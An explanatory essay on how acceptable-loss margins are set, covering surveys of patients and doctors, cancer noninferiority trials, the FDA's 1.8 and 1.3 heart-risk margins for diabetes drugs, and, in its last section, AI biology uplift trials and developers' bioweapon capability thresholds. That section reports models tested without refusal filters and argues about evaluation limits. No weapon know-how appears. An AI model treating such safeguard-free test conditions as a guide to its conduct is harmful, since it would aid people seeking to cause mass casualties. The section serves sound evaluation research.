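Researchers have begun to ask the people who would have to live with the loss. Pong, Fowler and colleagues (2022), in *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results*, surveyed 106 doctors and pharmacists in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Each read one of nine invented abstracts about critically ill children with bacteria in their blood. The imaginary trial compared 7 days of antibiotics with 14. The margin for deaths was 5, 10 or 20 percentage points, and the death rate on the longer treatment was 5%, 10% or 15%. In every version, more children died on the shorter treatment, but the result met the margin. The respondents then said whether they would accept it as a reason to shorten treatment:

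| Margin for deaths | Respondents | Accepted the shorter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 33 | 73% |
| 10 points | 34 | 79% |
| 20 points | 39 | 44% |

The respondents' answers differed between margins of 20 and 10 points, but not between 10 and 5. The death rate on the longer treatment didn't significantly affect their answers, although a 20-point margin would allow a death rate of 5% to rise to 25%. Nearly half accepted the widest margin, which suggests that many were responding to the word "noninferior" or to the estimated difference. Each abstract also gave that difference and its confidence interval, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the margin. It measures willingness to accept a result, and the loss a doctor would choose in advance may be quite different.

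Members of the public seem more cautious. Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023) surveyed 401 American adults online for *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*. About 51% said they would not join an antimicrobial trial that allowed the new drug to be 10% less effective. The others would want a clear benefit in return and their doctor's recommendation. The survey asked about antimicrobials in general, so respondents could not weigh the 10% loss against a particular illness or advantage.

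*Patient, care partner, and oncologist perspectives on clinically important survival thresholds* reports a smaller survey of 42 patients, 29 informal carers and 8 oncologists with experience of advanced cancer. The researchers asked about days spent at home rather than in health care. For a survival of six months, the groups' median acceptable loss ranged from 5 to 11 days. This was less than the smallest gain they considered important, 14 or 15 days, as the EMA expects.

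For comparison, a hazard ratio of 1.29 would cut a median survival of six months by about 41 days. Days at home are not the same as days of survival, and a survey of 79 people can't establish what loss patients would accept. But if patients would accept losing only 11 days of survival, the margin would have to be about 1.06, and a trial would need more than 10,000 deaths to test it.

Patients sometimes accept a wider margin than their doctors would. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* reviews a study of people with rectal cancer who could avoid major surgery at the risk of the tumour growing back. Patients would accept a 20% risk of regrowth within five years, while doctors would accept only 5%. Patients would also accept a five-year survival rate as low as 60%, while doctors wanted at least 75%. In another study in the same review, patients wanted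 a 10% gain in five-year survival before adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy, and doctors wanted only 5%. In both studies, patients gave the burden of treatment more weight than doctors did.

How researchers phrase the question also matters. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Older Adults with Lower-Risk Hormone Receptor-Positive Breast Cancer*, 66% of patients said they would have radiotherapy for any reduction in the risk of the cancer returning in the breast. Taken literally, this means they would accept no loss, so the margin would have to be zero. Yet 45% said they would be comfortable to some degree if their oncologist didn't offer radiotherapy, so some patients must have given both answers.

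### From opinions to a margin

Even consistent survey answers have to be combined into a single number. Sidi and colleagues propose asking doctors what share of the active control's effect a new drug should keep, and using the average answer. Their test allows for uncertainty in that average as well as in the trial's results. If a survey reaches only a few doctors, a statistical model uses facts such as years of experience to estimate what the others would have said.

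Doctors' opinions about the required share strongly affect the size of a trial. In one of their examples, raising the share from 70% to 71% increases the trial from 593 to 634 patients per group. In their simulations, they assume that doctors' answers average 70% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, requiring 58% would take about 300 patients per group, and requiring 82% would take about 1,650. A company that consults a single adviser can therefore get very different margins depending on whom it asks.

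Averaging makes the choice harder to manipulate, but it treats the acceptable loss as a fact that doctors estimate with some error. Doctors may instead disagree because they value survival and side effects differently, and averaging more answers would not remove that disagreement. The proposal also leaves out patients and expresses the acceptable loss as a fraction of the effect, which the EMA does not regard as a clinical justification.

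*Evidence-based sizing of non-inferiority trials using decision models* describes a way to derive the loss from its consequences. For a trial of omitting radiotherapy, researchers would weigh the harm of extra recurrences against the better quality of life without the treatment. In its simplest form:

acceptable increase in recurrences = harm of the treatment ÷ harm of one recurrence

Suppose that radiotherapy is as bad for the average patient as losing one week of healthy life, and that a recurrence is as bad as losing 50 weeks. Omitting radiotherapy is then worthwhile if it adds fewer than 2 recurrences per 100 patients (1 ÷ 50). If a recurrence is as bad as losing 25 weeks, the limit is 4. By the same reasoning, the 3-point margin in HYPORT-Adjuvant is acceptable if the two extra weeks of radiotherapy are at least 3% as bad as a recurrence.

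Those inputs are still judgments, and patients will disagree about them. But a patient can judge whether two weeks of hospital visits are 3% as bad as a recurrence, while few could judge whether a hazard ratio of 1.63 is acceptable. The calculated margin also doesn't depend on the budget.

### When patients get nothing in return

Participants in a noninferiority trial risk receiving a worse treatment. In *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues (2019) examined what cancer patients might gain in return. They found 23 drug trials, with 21,437 patients, that used survival as a main outcome. They considered a trial justified if the new treatment offered lower cost, less frequent treatment, easier administration or better quality of life.

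Nine of the trials (39%) offered none of these. Industry alone funded eight of the nine and co-funded the other. In one, a company compared lenvatinib with sorafenib in liver cancer. Patients take both drugs by mouth, and according to Gyawali and colleagues, lenvatinib cost more and offered no other benefits. The trial had the strictest hazard-ratio margin, 1.08, and met it with a ratio of 0.92 and a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.06. A strict margin limits the loss patients might suffer but doesn't give them a reason to accept it.

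The four benefits are open to dispute. Gyawali and colleagues counted a trial of pemetrexed as unjustified because the drug was expensive, although it caused fewer of some side effects. A second effective drug can also help patients who can't tolerate the first. Participants in the 23 trials did no worse on average with the new treatments. The pooled hazard ratio for death was 0.97, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.02. But in one trial the new treatment was significantly worse, with a ratio of 1.43.

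The favourable average doesn't answer the ethical objection, because patients had to decide whether to take part before anyone knew the results. To decide, they needed to know what loss the researchers were prepared to accept. Fourteen of the 20 trials with a hazard-ratio margin allowed the death rate to rise by 20% or more. One used an 80% confidence interval, so a treatment exactly as bad as the margin had a 10% chance of passing instead of the usual 2.5%.

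The choice of an acceptable loss is even harder to explain honestly in most cancer drug trials. Of the 74 noninferiority drug trials that Gyawali and colleagues identified, 51 did not use survival as a main outcome. Many cancer trials measure tumour growth instead, and researchers often can't say how much a given loss on that measure would shorten survival.

Morlock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that consent forms for antimicrobial trials do not explain the margin, and 81% of their own respondents said it would be important to know that a trial had a noninferiority design. When the outcome is survival, researchers can explain the margin in plain terms. If patients typically live a year on the standard drug and the margin is 1.29, researchers could say that they will call the new drug noninferior if they can rule out nine or more extra deaths per 100 patients in that year, even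 if they cannot rule out eight.

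## Diabetes drugs and a limit on added heart risk

A safety margin limits how much harm a new drug may add, whereas the margins in the cancer trials limited how much of an old drug's benefit patients could lose. The FDA set two safety margins for type 2 diabetes drugs in its guidance document *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008): companies should rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 afterwards. The risk ratio is the rate of cardiovascular events (mainly heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths) on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group, so 1.8 means a rate 80% higher.

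Companies win approval for diabetes drugs by showing that they lower HbA1c, a blood measurement that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lowering HbA1c reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, and HbA1c is a poor predictor of heart attacks and strokes, so a drug can lower blood sugar and still cause heart attacks.

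An FDA background document for its advisers (FDA, 2018) lists cases that had raised the fear that diabetes drugs could add heart risk. Patients on tolbutamide, an early diabetes pill, had died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone. Muraglitazar, which the FDA never approved, had a risk ratio of 2.23 for death, heart attack or stroke.

### A margin without an M1

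For streptokinase, the margin could be no larger than M1, which was 2.1 percentage points. Researchers can't find a similar limit for heart attacks caused by a diabetes drug, because the comparator is usually a placebo, which has no effect for the new drug to lose. A drug with a risk ratio of 1.31 is only slightly more harmful than one with a ratio of 1.29, and old trials can't show at what point the harm becomes too great.

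A safety margin is closer to M2 than to M1, because someone has to judge how much added harm is tolerable. The FDA often sets M2 at half of M1, but here there is no M1 to halve, so regulators have to weigh the added harm against the drug's benefits to patients.

Suppose that for every 1,000 patients treated for a year, a diabetes drug prevents eye and kidney damage that they would consider as bad as four heart attacks in total. If those patients would have had 20 heart attacks without the drug, it does more harm than good when they have more than 24, so the break-even risk ratio is 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2. The ratio is 1.4 for a drug with twice the benefit, and close to 1 for a drug that works no better than a safe one already on sale.

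The FDA applied the same safety margins, 1.8 and 1.3, to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, regardless of the drug's benefit. Yet the FDA's *Transcript for Media Availability* (2008) records a press call in which Jenkins, the director of its Office of New Drugs, said the agency was "much more willing to accept higher levels of risk" for drugs with significant benefits over existing treatment. The guidance accounts for benefit only through a separate condition, that the overall balance of benefits and risks must support approval. A drug could therefore meet both margins and still be refused.

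The FDA could have avoided choosing a margin by requiring proof that each drug protects the heart. Goldfine (2008), in *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies*, lists whether to require this among the questions before the FDA's advisory panel in July 2008, when she was a member. The panel wanted companies to rule out added risk but not necessarily to show a benefit, according to FDA staff slides published with Chong (2018), *Introductory Remarks*. This was reasonable for drugs that doctors prescribe to lower blood sugar, but someone then had to choose how much added risk companies must rule out.

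### From a ratio to a count of events

Before applying for approval, a company can pool its earlier trials, run one large safety trial or combine the two. If the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA can approve the drug but will generally require a further trial to show that the upper bound is below 1.3. If the upper bound is below 1.3, a further trial generally isn't necessary.

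The size of these trials depends on the number of events, and only indirectly on the number of patients. When the two groups are equal and have similar numbers of events, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2 ÷ √events. A harmless drug has a true ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero. For such a drug to have a 90% chance of passing, the margin has to lie 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors above zero on the log scale. Solving for the number of events gives:

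events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln HR)²

Here HR is the margin, expressed as a hazard ratio. For 1.8, the logarithm is 0.588 and the formula gives about 122 events. For 1.3, the logarithm is 0.262 and the answer is about 611. The FDA slides give the same figures, along with those for three other possible margins:

| Margin | Events needed | Largest observed ratio that passes | Patient-years needed if 3% have an event each year |
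|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 2,933 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

The third column is the margin divided by the ratio of the upper confidence bound to the estimate. With 611 events, the upper bound is about 1.17 times the estimate, so the third column is 1.3 ÷ 1.17, or 1.11. The slides include invented results for trials of this size. A trial with 316 events on the drug and 295 on the comparator has a ratio of 1.07 and an upper bound of 1.25, so it passes. Moving ten events from the comparator to the drug, for 326 and 285, raises the ratio to 1.14 and the upper bound to 1.33, so the trial fails.

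A company planning a trial for either margin usually assumes that the drug is harmless. The chance that a harmful drug passes follows from the same standard errors:

| True risk ratio | Chance of excluding 1.8 with 122 events | Chance of excluding 1.3 with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | below 0.1% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | practically none |

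The first test is good at stopping drugs that more than double the risk, as tolbutamide and muraglitazar may have done. It is much worse at stopping drugs that cause moderate harm. A drug that raises the risk by 30%, which the FDA would consider unacceptable after approval, has a 44% chance of passing the test before approval. In the analysis that raised the alarm about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, the estimated increase in heart attacks was 43%. A drug that raised all cardiovascular events by that much would pass the first test about one time in four and the second less than one time in 1,000.

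The FDA added a safeguard to the first test by warning companies that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. The warning mattered only for unusually large programmes, because with 460 or fewer events the interval around 1.5 would extend past 1.8. In a trial with 122 events, for example, a drug could pass only if its observed ratio was no higher than 1.26.

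### Reasons for 1.8 and 1.3

The FDA's guidance gives no reason for either margin. Before stating them, it cites the advisory panel's meeting of 1 and 2 July 2008 and "other available data and information". *avandia effect* (2008), a trade press article from In Vivo Blog, reports that the panel voted 14 to 2 to make cardiovascular safety a standard requirement. That vote settled whether drugs without any warning sign needed such evidence, but not how much added risk companies had to exclude.

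Accounts differ on the panel's view of the number. On the press call just after the meeting, Jenkins said the panel "didn't specifically define what the unacceptable level of risk would be". Ten years later, the FDA told a new panel that a majority in 2008 had considered an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. Both statements can be true, since members could have discussed a range without voting on it. If so, 1.3 is the middle of a range that most of the advisers considered reasonable.

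This expert judgment is a clinical reason of a kind, but the FDA's account doesn't give the members' reasons for finding that range acceptable, the number of extra heart attacks they had in mind, or the benefit that would make up for them. The members may also have considered the size of the trials. By the formula above, a margin of 1.2 would have required about 1,260 events, and a margin of 1.4 only about 370.

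The 1.8 is well outside the range, so the panel's view of acceptable risk can't explain it. On the press call, Jenkins described it as a matter of timing, saying many members supported a test before approval to screen for a large increase in risk, with confirmation later. Temple, another senior FDA official, said some members wanted an early long-term study "to rule out very large risks". Neither gave a figure for a very large risk.

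The most likely reason the FDA chose 1.8 is feasibility. At the time of the meeting, it asked companies to test a diabetes drug on at least 2,500 patients, about 1,500 of them for a year or more. Most patients were in their fifties, and companies often excluded people with recent or serious heart disease. When the FDA reviewed three new drugs in 2008, it counted 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events in their trials. With 40 events split evenly between two equal groups, the upper bound would be 1.86, which is above the 1.8 limit. To give a drug with no added heart risk a 90% chance of passing with 40 events, the FDA would have needed a margin of about 2.8.

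Meeting a margin of 1.8 required three times as many events as the largest of those programmes had, and meeting 1.3 required 15 times as many. The FDA slides also list continued reliance on HbA1c for initial approval as an aim of the guidance. If companies had needed to meet the 1.3 margin before approval, every new diabetes drug would have waited for a trial of about 20,000 patient-years.

The 18 to 40 events in the older programmes reflected the FDA's rules at the time more than any limit on what companies could do. After 2008, companies collected 178 events for dapagliflozin before approval and 201 for canagliflozin, using a somewhat broader definition of an event. Of the 201, 161 came from an early look at a large safety trial that was still running. For semaglutide, the company ran a separate trial of 3,297 patients before approval, designed to continue until at least 122 had had an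 event.

Feasibility is a better argument for testing in two stages than for the size of the final margin. A loose first margin is defensible if a stricter test follows soon, because the second test limits how long patients are exposed to an uncertain risk. But patients who take the drug in the meantime still bear that risk. If 200,000 people took a drug with a true ratio of 1.3 for the three years before the second trial ended, and 20 in 1,000 would have had an event each year without it, the drug would cause about 3,600 extra events.

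The EMA's 2025 draft explicitly extends its demand for a clinical justification to cardiovascular outcome trials. The panel's range would begin to justify the 1.3 limit, but a fuller justification would have to describe the harm as events that patients can picture and explain what patients get in return. There is no such justification for 1.8 as a final limit, and the FDA never used it as one.

### How many extra events a ratio allows

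If 20 in every 1,000 patients have an event each year on placebo, a ratio of 1.8 means 36 on the drug, or 16 extra. A ratio of 1.3 means 26, or 6 extra. A drug that just passes probably does less harm than these limits allow, because in trials of the planned size the best estimate can be no higher than 1.26 for the 1.8 limit and 1.11 for the 1.3 limit. Those estimates correspond to about 5 and 2 extra events.

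The extra events increase in proportion to the patients' risk without the drug. On the press call, Dal Pan, who worked on drug safety at the FDA, put the rate of heart attacks in people with diabetes at around 2% to 4% a year. The table also includes a lower rate, for younger and healthier patients:

| Events per 1,000 patient-years on placebo | Extra events at a ratio of 1.8 | Extra events at a ratio of 1.3 | Patient-years needed to exclude 1.3 |
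|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 61,100 |
| 20 | 16 | 6 | 30,550 |
| 40 | 32 | 12 | 15,275 |

The same margin of 1.3 allows four times as much harm in the bottom row as in the top one, so telling patients that the company has "excluded a 30% increase" means something very different for each group. If the benefit of lower blood sugar is similar for both groups, a ratio that is acceptable for the healthier patients may be too high for those with heart disease.

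Companies still want high-risk patients in these trials because they reduce the number of patient-years needed, as the last column shows. A trial in patients with a 4% yearly risk needs a quarter as many patient-years as one in patients with a 1% risk. The FDA recommended enrolling older patients and those with advanced disease or some kidney damage, partly because they have more events and partly because they are likely to take the drug once it is approved. But the result applies to healthier patients only if the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, and a trial with few healthy patients can't test that.

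An absolute margin would reverse the incentive. Suppose the FDA had allowed at most 6 extra events per 1,000 patient-years. For patients with a yearly risk of 1%, that limit equals a ratio of 1.6, which a trial could exclude with about 190 events and 19,000 patient-years. For patients with a yearly risk of 4%, it equals a ratio of 1.15, which a trial would need about 2,150 events and 54,000 patient-years to exclude. Companies would then save money by enrolling healthy patients, who are the least informative about harm to people with heart disease. This is a practical reason to use a ratio in the trial, though the FDA could still have converted the ratio into extra events when deciding whether the margin was acceptable.

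Combining several kinds of event in one ratio can also hide a larger increase in one of them. If heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths each make up a third of the events, a drug that affects only strokes could raise them to 1.9 times the placebo rate before the combined ratio reached 1.3. The FDA let companies add urgent operations to open blocked arteries and hospital stays for acute heart disease. Including these events gets a trial to 611 sooner, but it pulls the ratio towards 1 if the drug doesn't affect them.

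### What a placebo group leaves open

Most of these trials compared the drug with a placebo, so they measured the added risk directly and did not need the constancy assumption. Assay sensitivity remains a problem. In E10, the FDA says a "critical" question is whether a placebo-controlled safety comparison could have found a difference.

A careless trial can make a harmful drug look safe, just as it can make a weak drug look effective. If a drug raises risk by 60% only while patients take it, and they spend half of the trial off it, the trial will find an average risk ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.6. Misdiagnosis has a similar effect. If there are 20 real events per 1,000 patient-years on placebo, and doctors mistake another 10 episodes per 1,000 patient-years in each group for heart attacks, a true ratio of 1.45 becomes (29 + 10) ÷ (20 + 10) = 1.3.

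Counting events doesn't solve this, because false events count toward the trial's target just as real ones do. A trial with the full 611 events can therefore have a narrow confidence interval around a misleading ratio. In its guidance, the FDA addresses this by asking for an independent committee to check each event without knowing which drug the patient took. Before 2008, companies relied on their investigators' reports and often didn't collect the events systematically.

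Duration matters for a similar reason. A company could reach 611 events by following 40,000 high-risk patients for six months, but the trial would miss a risk that takes a year to develop. The FDA noted that diabetes trials typically lasted three to six months and suggested a minimum of about two years, since patients take these drugs for much longer.

Patients in both groups of the large safety trials could take other diabetes drugs, and doctors could adjust those drugs during the trial. Patients on placebo may have needed more of them to control their blood sugar. If the added drugs raised the risk of heart attacks, the new drug would look safer than it is, and if they lowered the risk, it would look less safe. The trials therefore compared two ways of treating diabetes, which is useful to doctors but doesn't isolate the effect of the new drug.

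The problem is larger when a company pools trials before approval, because the FDA accepted trials against older diabetes drugs in the same analysis as trials against placebo. If an older drug raises the risk by 20% over placebo, a new drug with a risk ratio of 1.3 against the older drug has a risk ratio of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 against placebo. To interpret a trial against an older drug, researchers need to know that drug's effect on the heart and assume it hasn't changed. The EMA's draft reduces this problem by recommending the best available treatment as the comparator in safety trials, though the best treatment for blood sugar may not be the safest for the heart.

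To prove a safety trial's assay sensitivity directly, researchers would have to add a group on a drug known to cause heart attacks, which no ethics committee would allow. The strongest available evidence is a finding that the new drug lowers risk, because it shows that the trial could detect a difference. By October 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the FDA's 2008 guidance. None found an added cardiovascular risk, and some found a lower one. For the others, the evidence of assay sensitivity is still how well the companies ran them. In March 2020, the FDA issued a draft to replace the guidance (FDA, 2020).

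## Trials of AI help in biology and a limit on added risk

Just as the FDA had to decide how much heart risk a diabetes drug could add, AI developers have to decide how much a model may help someone who is trying to make a biological weapon. Most have put their limit in words, as a capability threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collects the thresholds of six companies, which are close variations on one idea. A model reaches the threshold when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or release a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each developer must judge for itself what those words mean.

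Uplift trials can turn such words into numbers. Researchers give some participants an AI model and the internet, give the rest only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do at the same task. If the AI group does twice as well, the uplift ratio is 2. Because the no-AI group is in the same trial, researchers measure the added help directly. Like the diabetes trials against placebo, uplift trials therefore don't need the constancy assumption.

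A harmless diabetes drug has a risk ratio of 1, but a useful AI model should have an uplift ratio above 1 on most biology tasks, because people want it to help with biology. Whoever sets a limit on uplift therefore has to allow some help and specify how much.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

The largest public laboratory trial is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks without teaching. The main outcome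 was finishing three of these tasks, which together represent part of the work of producing a virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

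Other results weakly suggest some uplift. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and in one of them 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated the uplift for a typical task of this kind at 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the planned one, but it uses far more of the data.

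Two pilot studies had tried this earlier. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory into two groups of five. Three of the five people with an AI model completed a three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 20 by the usual formula. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial with eight people, in which the company saw no evidence of uplift. Nearly everyone did well on the basic tasks, so an AI model had little room to help.

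Results differed for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted. The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, while 47 others worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

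### The numbers Anthropic stated

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about its own trials. In July 2025 it was the only one of seven developers for which Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one. It reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models:

| Model and date | Participants and task | Result with the model | Limit stated |
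|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10, up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon | 42% of points against 25%, a ratio of 1.70 | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The same | 63% against 25%, a ratio of 2.53 | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD-level experts, four days to write a virology protocol | A ratio of 1.97, and 5.8 critical failures on average | A ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 |
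| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists, 12 with the model and 6 without, three days for a virology protocol | 4.3 critical failures on average | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 |

A critical failure is a single error that would ruin the whole procedure. The limits in the last two rows mark results that Anthropic would consider notable, but crossing one would not have settled the matter on its own.

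The limits of 2.8 and 5 are the closest AI counterpart to the FDA's 1.8 and 1.3. In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic attributes the AI limits to its threat analysis but gives none of the estimates behind them. It also says written plans are a much weaker proxy for a real attack, but that it used similar limits for them to be conservative.

No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the groups' scores, it was also unreachable, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The lower limit of 2.8 was reachable, as it corresponds to a score of 70%.

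Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, yet Anthropic called it so close that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it applied them. This is the reasoning of a noninferiority trial, but the card gives no confidence interval for the ratio. It gives each score with a figure after a plus-or-minus sign (63% ± 13% for Opus 4, 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4 and 25% ± 13% for the control group) and doesn't define that figure. An approximate interval for the ratio depends heavily on what it is:

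| Meaning of the figure after ± | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of participants' scores (assuming nine per group) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The interval for Opus 4 extends past 2.8 on every reading, so Anthropic's caution was justified. Its conclusion that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold is harder to support from this trial, because Sonnet 4's upper bound is under 2.8 only on the first reading. Anthropic also had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including tests by outside biosecurity experts.

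With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, even closer to the limit. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. Experts using the model scored 0.668 on average, and a score of 0.678 would have brought the ratio to 2. Any confidence interval around 1.97 includes values above 2. Anthropic called the limit highly conservative and said it might change the limit.

Neither of the two uplift trials in the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview uses a ratio as its limit. In one of them Anthropic counts critical failures, and the limit is now an average of fewer than 1.8, down from 4.5 in November. The biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old limit but is far from the new one. There is a decent argument for the change, since a protocol with even one critical failure probably wouldn't work. But Anthropic changed the limit just as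 a model reached it, and a drug company that did this would have to convince the regulator that it hadn't seen the results first.

Anthropic defines its formal thresholds in words. One covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers novel weapons with the potential for a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that can "significantly help" dangerous groups, has since changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic had explained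 in April that the old wording, read literally, would apply to any model that made such groups more productive.

### Which limits an interval excludes

The laboratory trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 can be tested against any limit, just like the interval from a drug trial. The last column uses the standard sample-size formula with a 6.6% success rate. It gives the number of people a trial would need, in both groups together, for a 90% chance of excluding each limit if the AI model gave no help at all:

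| Limit on the uplift ratio | Laboratory trial (0.24 to 2.62) | Computer tasks (2.63 to 6.87) | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excluded | Not excluded | 230 |
| 2.8 | Excluded | Not excluded | 560 |
| 2 | Not excluded | Exceeded | 1,240 |
| 1.8 | Not excluded | Exceeded | 1,720 |
| 1.3 | Not excluded | Exceeded | 8,600 |

The laboratory trial had only 153 participants, so it excluded 2.8 partly by luck. Four participants succeeded in the AI group and five in the internet group. If those counts had been swapped, the upper bound would have been about 4. With so few successes, the choice of formula also matters. Hong and colleagues used a method suited to small numbers, but the simpler method that most textbooks teach gives an upper bound of 2.83, just above 2.8.

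The last column is also optimistic. If the true uplift is 1.42, a trial needs about 1,100 people to exclude an uplift of 2.8. Nobody has run a laboratory trial that large, and a trial that could exclude 1.3 is hard to imagine.

On computer tasks, by contrast, the lower bound of 2.63 shows that the models more than doubled novices' accuracy. A developer with a limit of 2 would have to conclude that these models had crossed it, while a developer with a limit of 2.8 could not tell whether they had. Both columns describe models from 2025 and people with little training in biology, so the choice of task can determine whether a model passes.

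### From an uplift ratio to expected harm

Suppose a trial did establish an uplift ratio of 2. To say whether that is acceptable, someone has to connect it with the number of people who might be hurt:

expected added harm = attempts × baseline success × (uplift ratio − 1) × harm per success

Baseline success is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups a year try to cause an epidemic, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and that a success kills 100,000 people. The expected toll without AI is then 2 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 200 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, since in almost every year nobody would succeed. If AI multiplies each group's chance of success by 2.8, it adds 200 × 1.8 = 360 expected deaths a year.

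Now let the baseline chance be ten times lower or ten times higher:

| Uplift ratio | Added deaths a year, baseline 1 in 10,000 | Baseline 1 in 1,000 | Baseline 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6 | 60 | 600 |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2.8 | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |

The calculation can also run backwards, from the harm that people would accept to a limit on uplift:

largest acceptable ratio = 1 + acceptable added harm ÷ (attempts × baseline success × harm per success)

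If society would accept 100 added deaths a year in return for the model's other benefits, the largest acceptable ratio is 6 with the lower baseline, 1.5 with the middle one and 1.05 with the higher one. All of Anthropic's ratio limits lie between 1.5 and 6, so a tenfold error in one input matters more than the choice among those limits. The number of attempts and the harm per success are at least as uncertain as the baseline, and errors in them have the same effect.

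The formula holds the number of attempts constant, but groups that would never have tried might do so if an AI model made success look possible. If attempts doubled to four a year and the ratio was 2.8, the added toll in the middle column would be 920 deaths instead of 360. A ratio also doesn't work for people who have no chance of success without help, since any success is then an infinite increase. For them the formula has to use the difference between the success rates with and without help.

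Anthropic runs its trials on models without safeguards, so the measured uplift is what an attacker would get if every safeguard failed. If safeguards blocked the model's help in nine out of ten attempts, 360 added deaths would become 36. A developer can therefore use a limit on the unprotected model to determine when safeguards are needed, but needs a separate estimate of how well they work.

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

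The diabetes trials counted heart attacks, the harm in question. No ethical trial can count biological attacks, so researchers measure a substitute, much as companies used HbA1c before 2008. A better score on the substitute may not mean a greater chance of success. In the Opus 4 trial, the model raised the score from 25% to 63%, but every participant's plan contained critical failures and, as far as anyone can tell, none would have worked.

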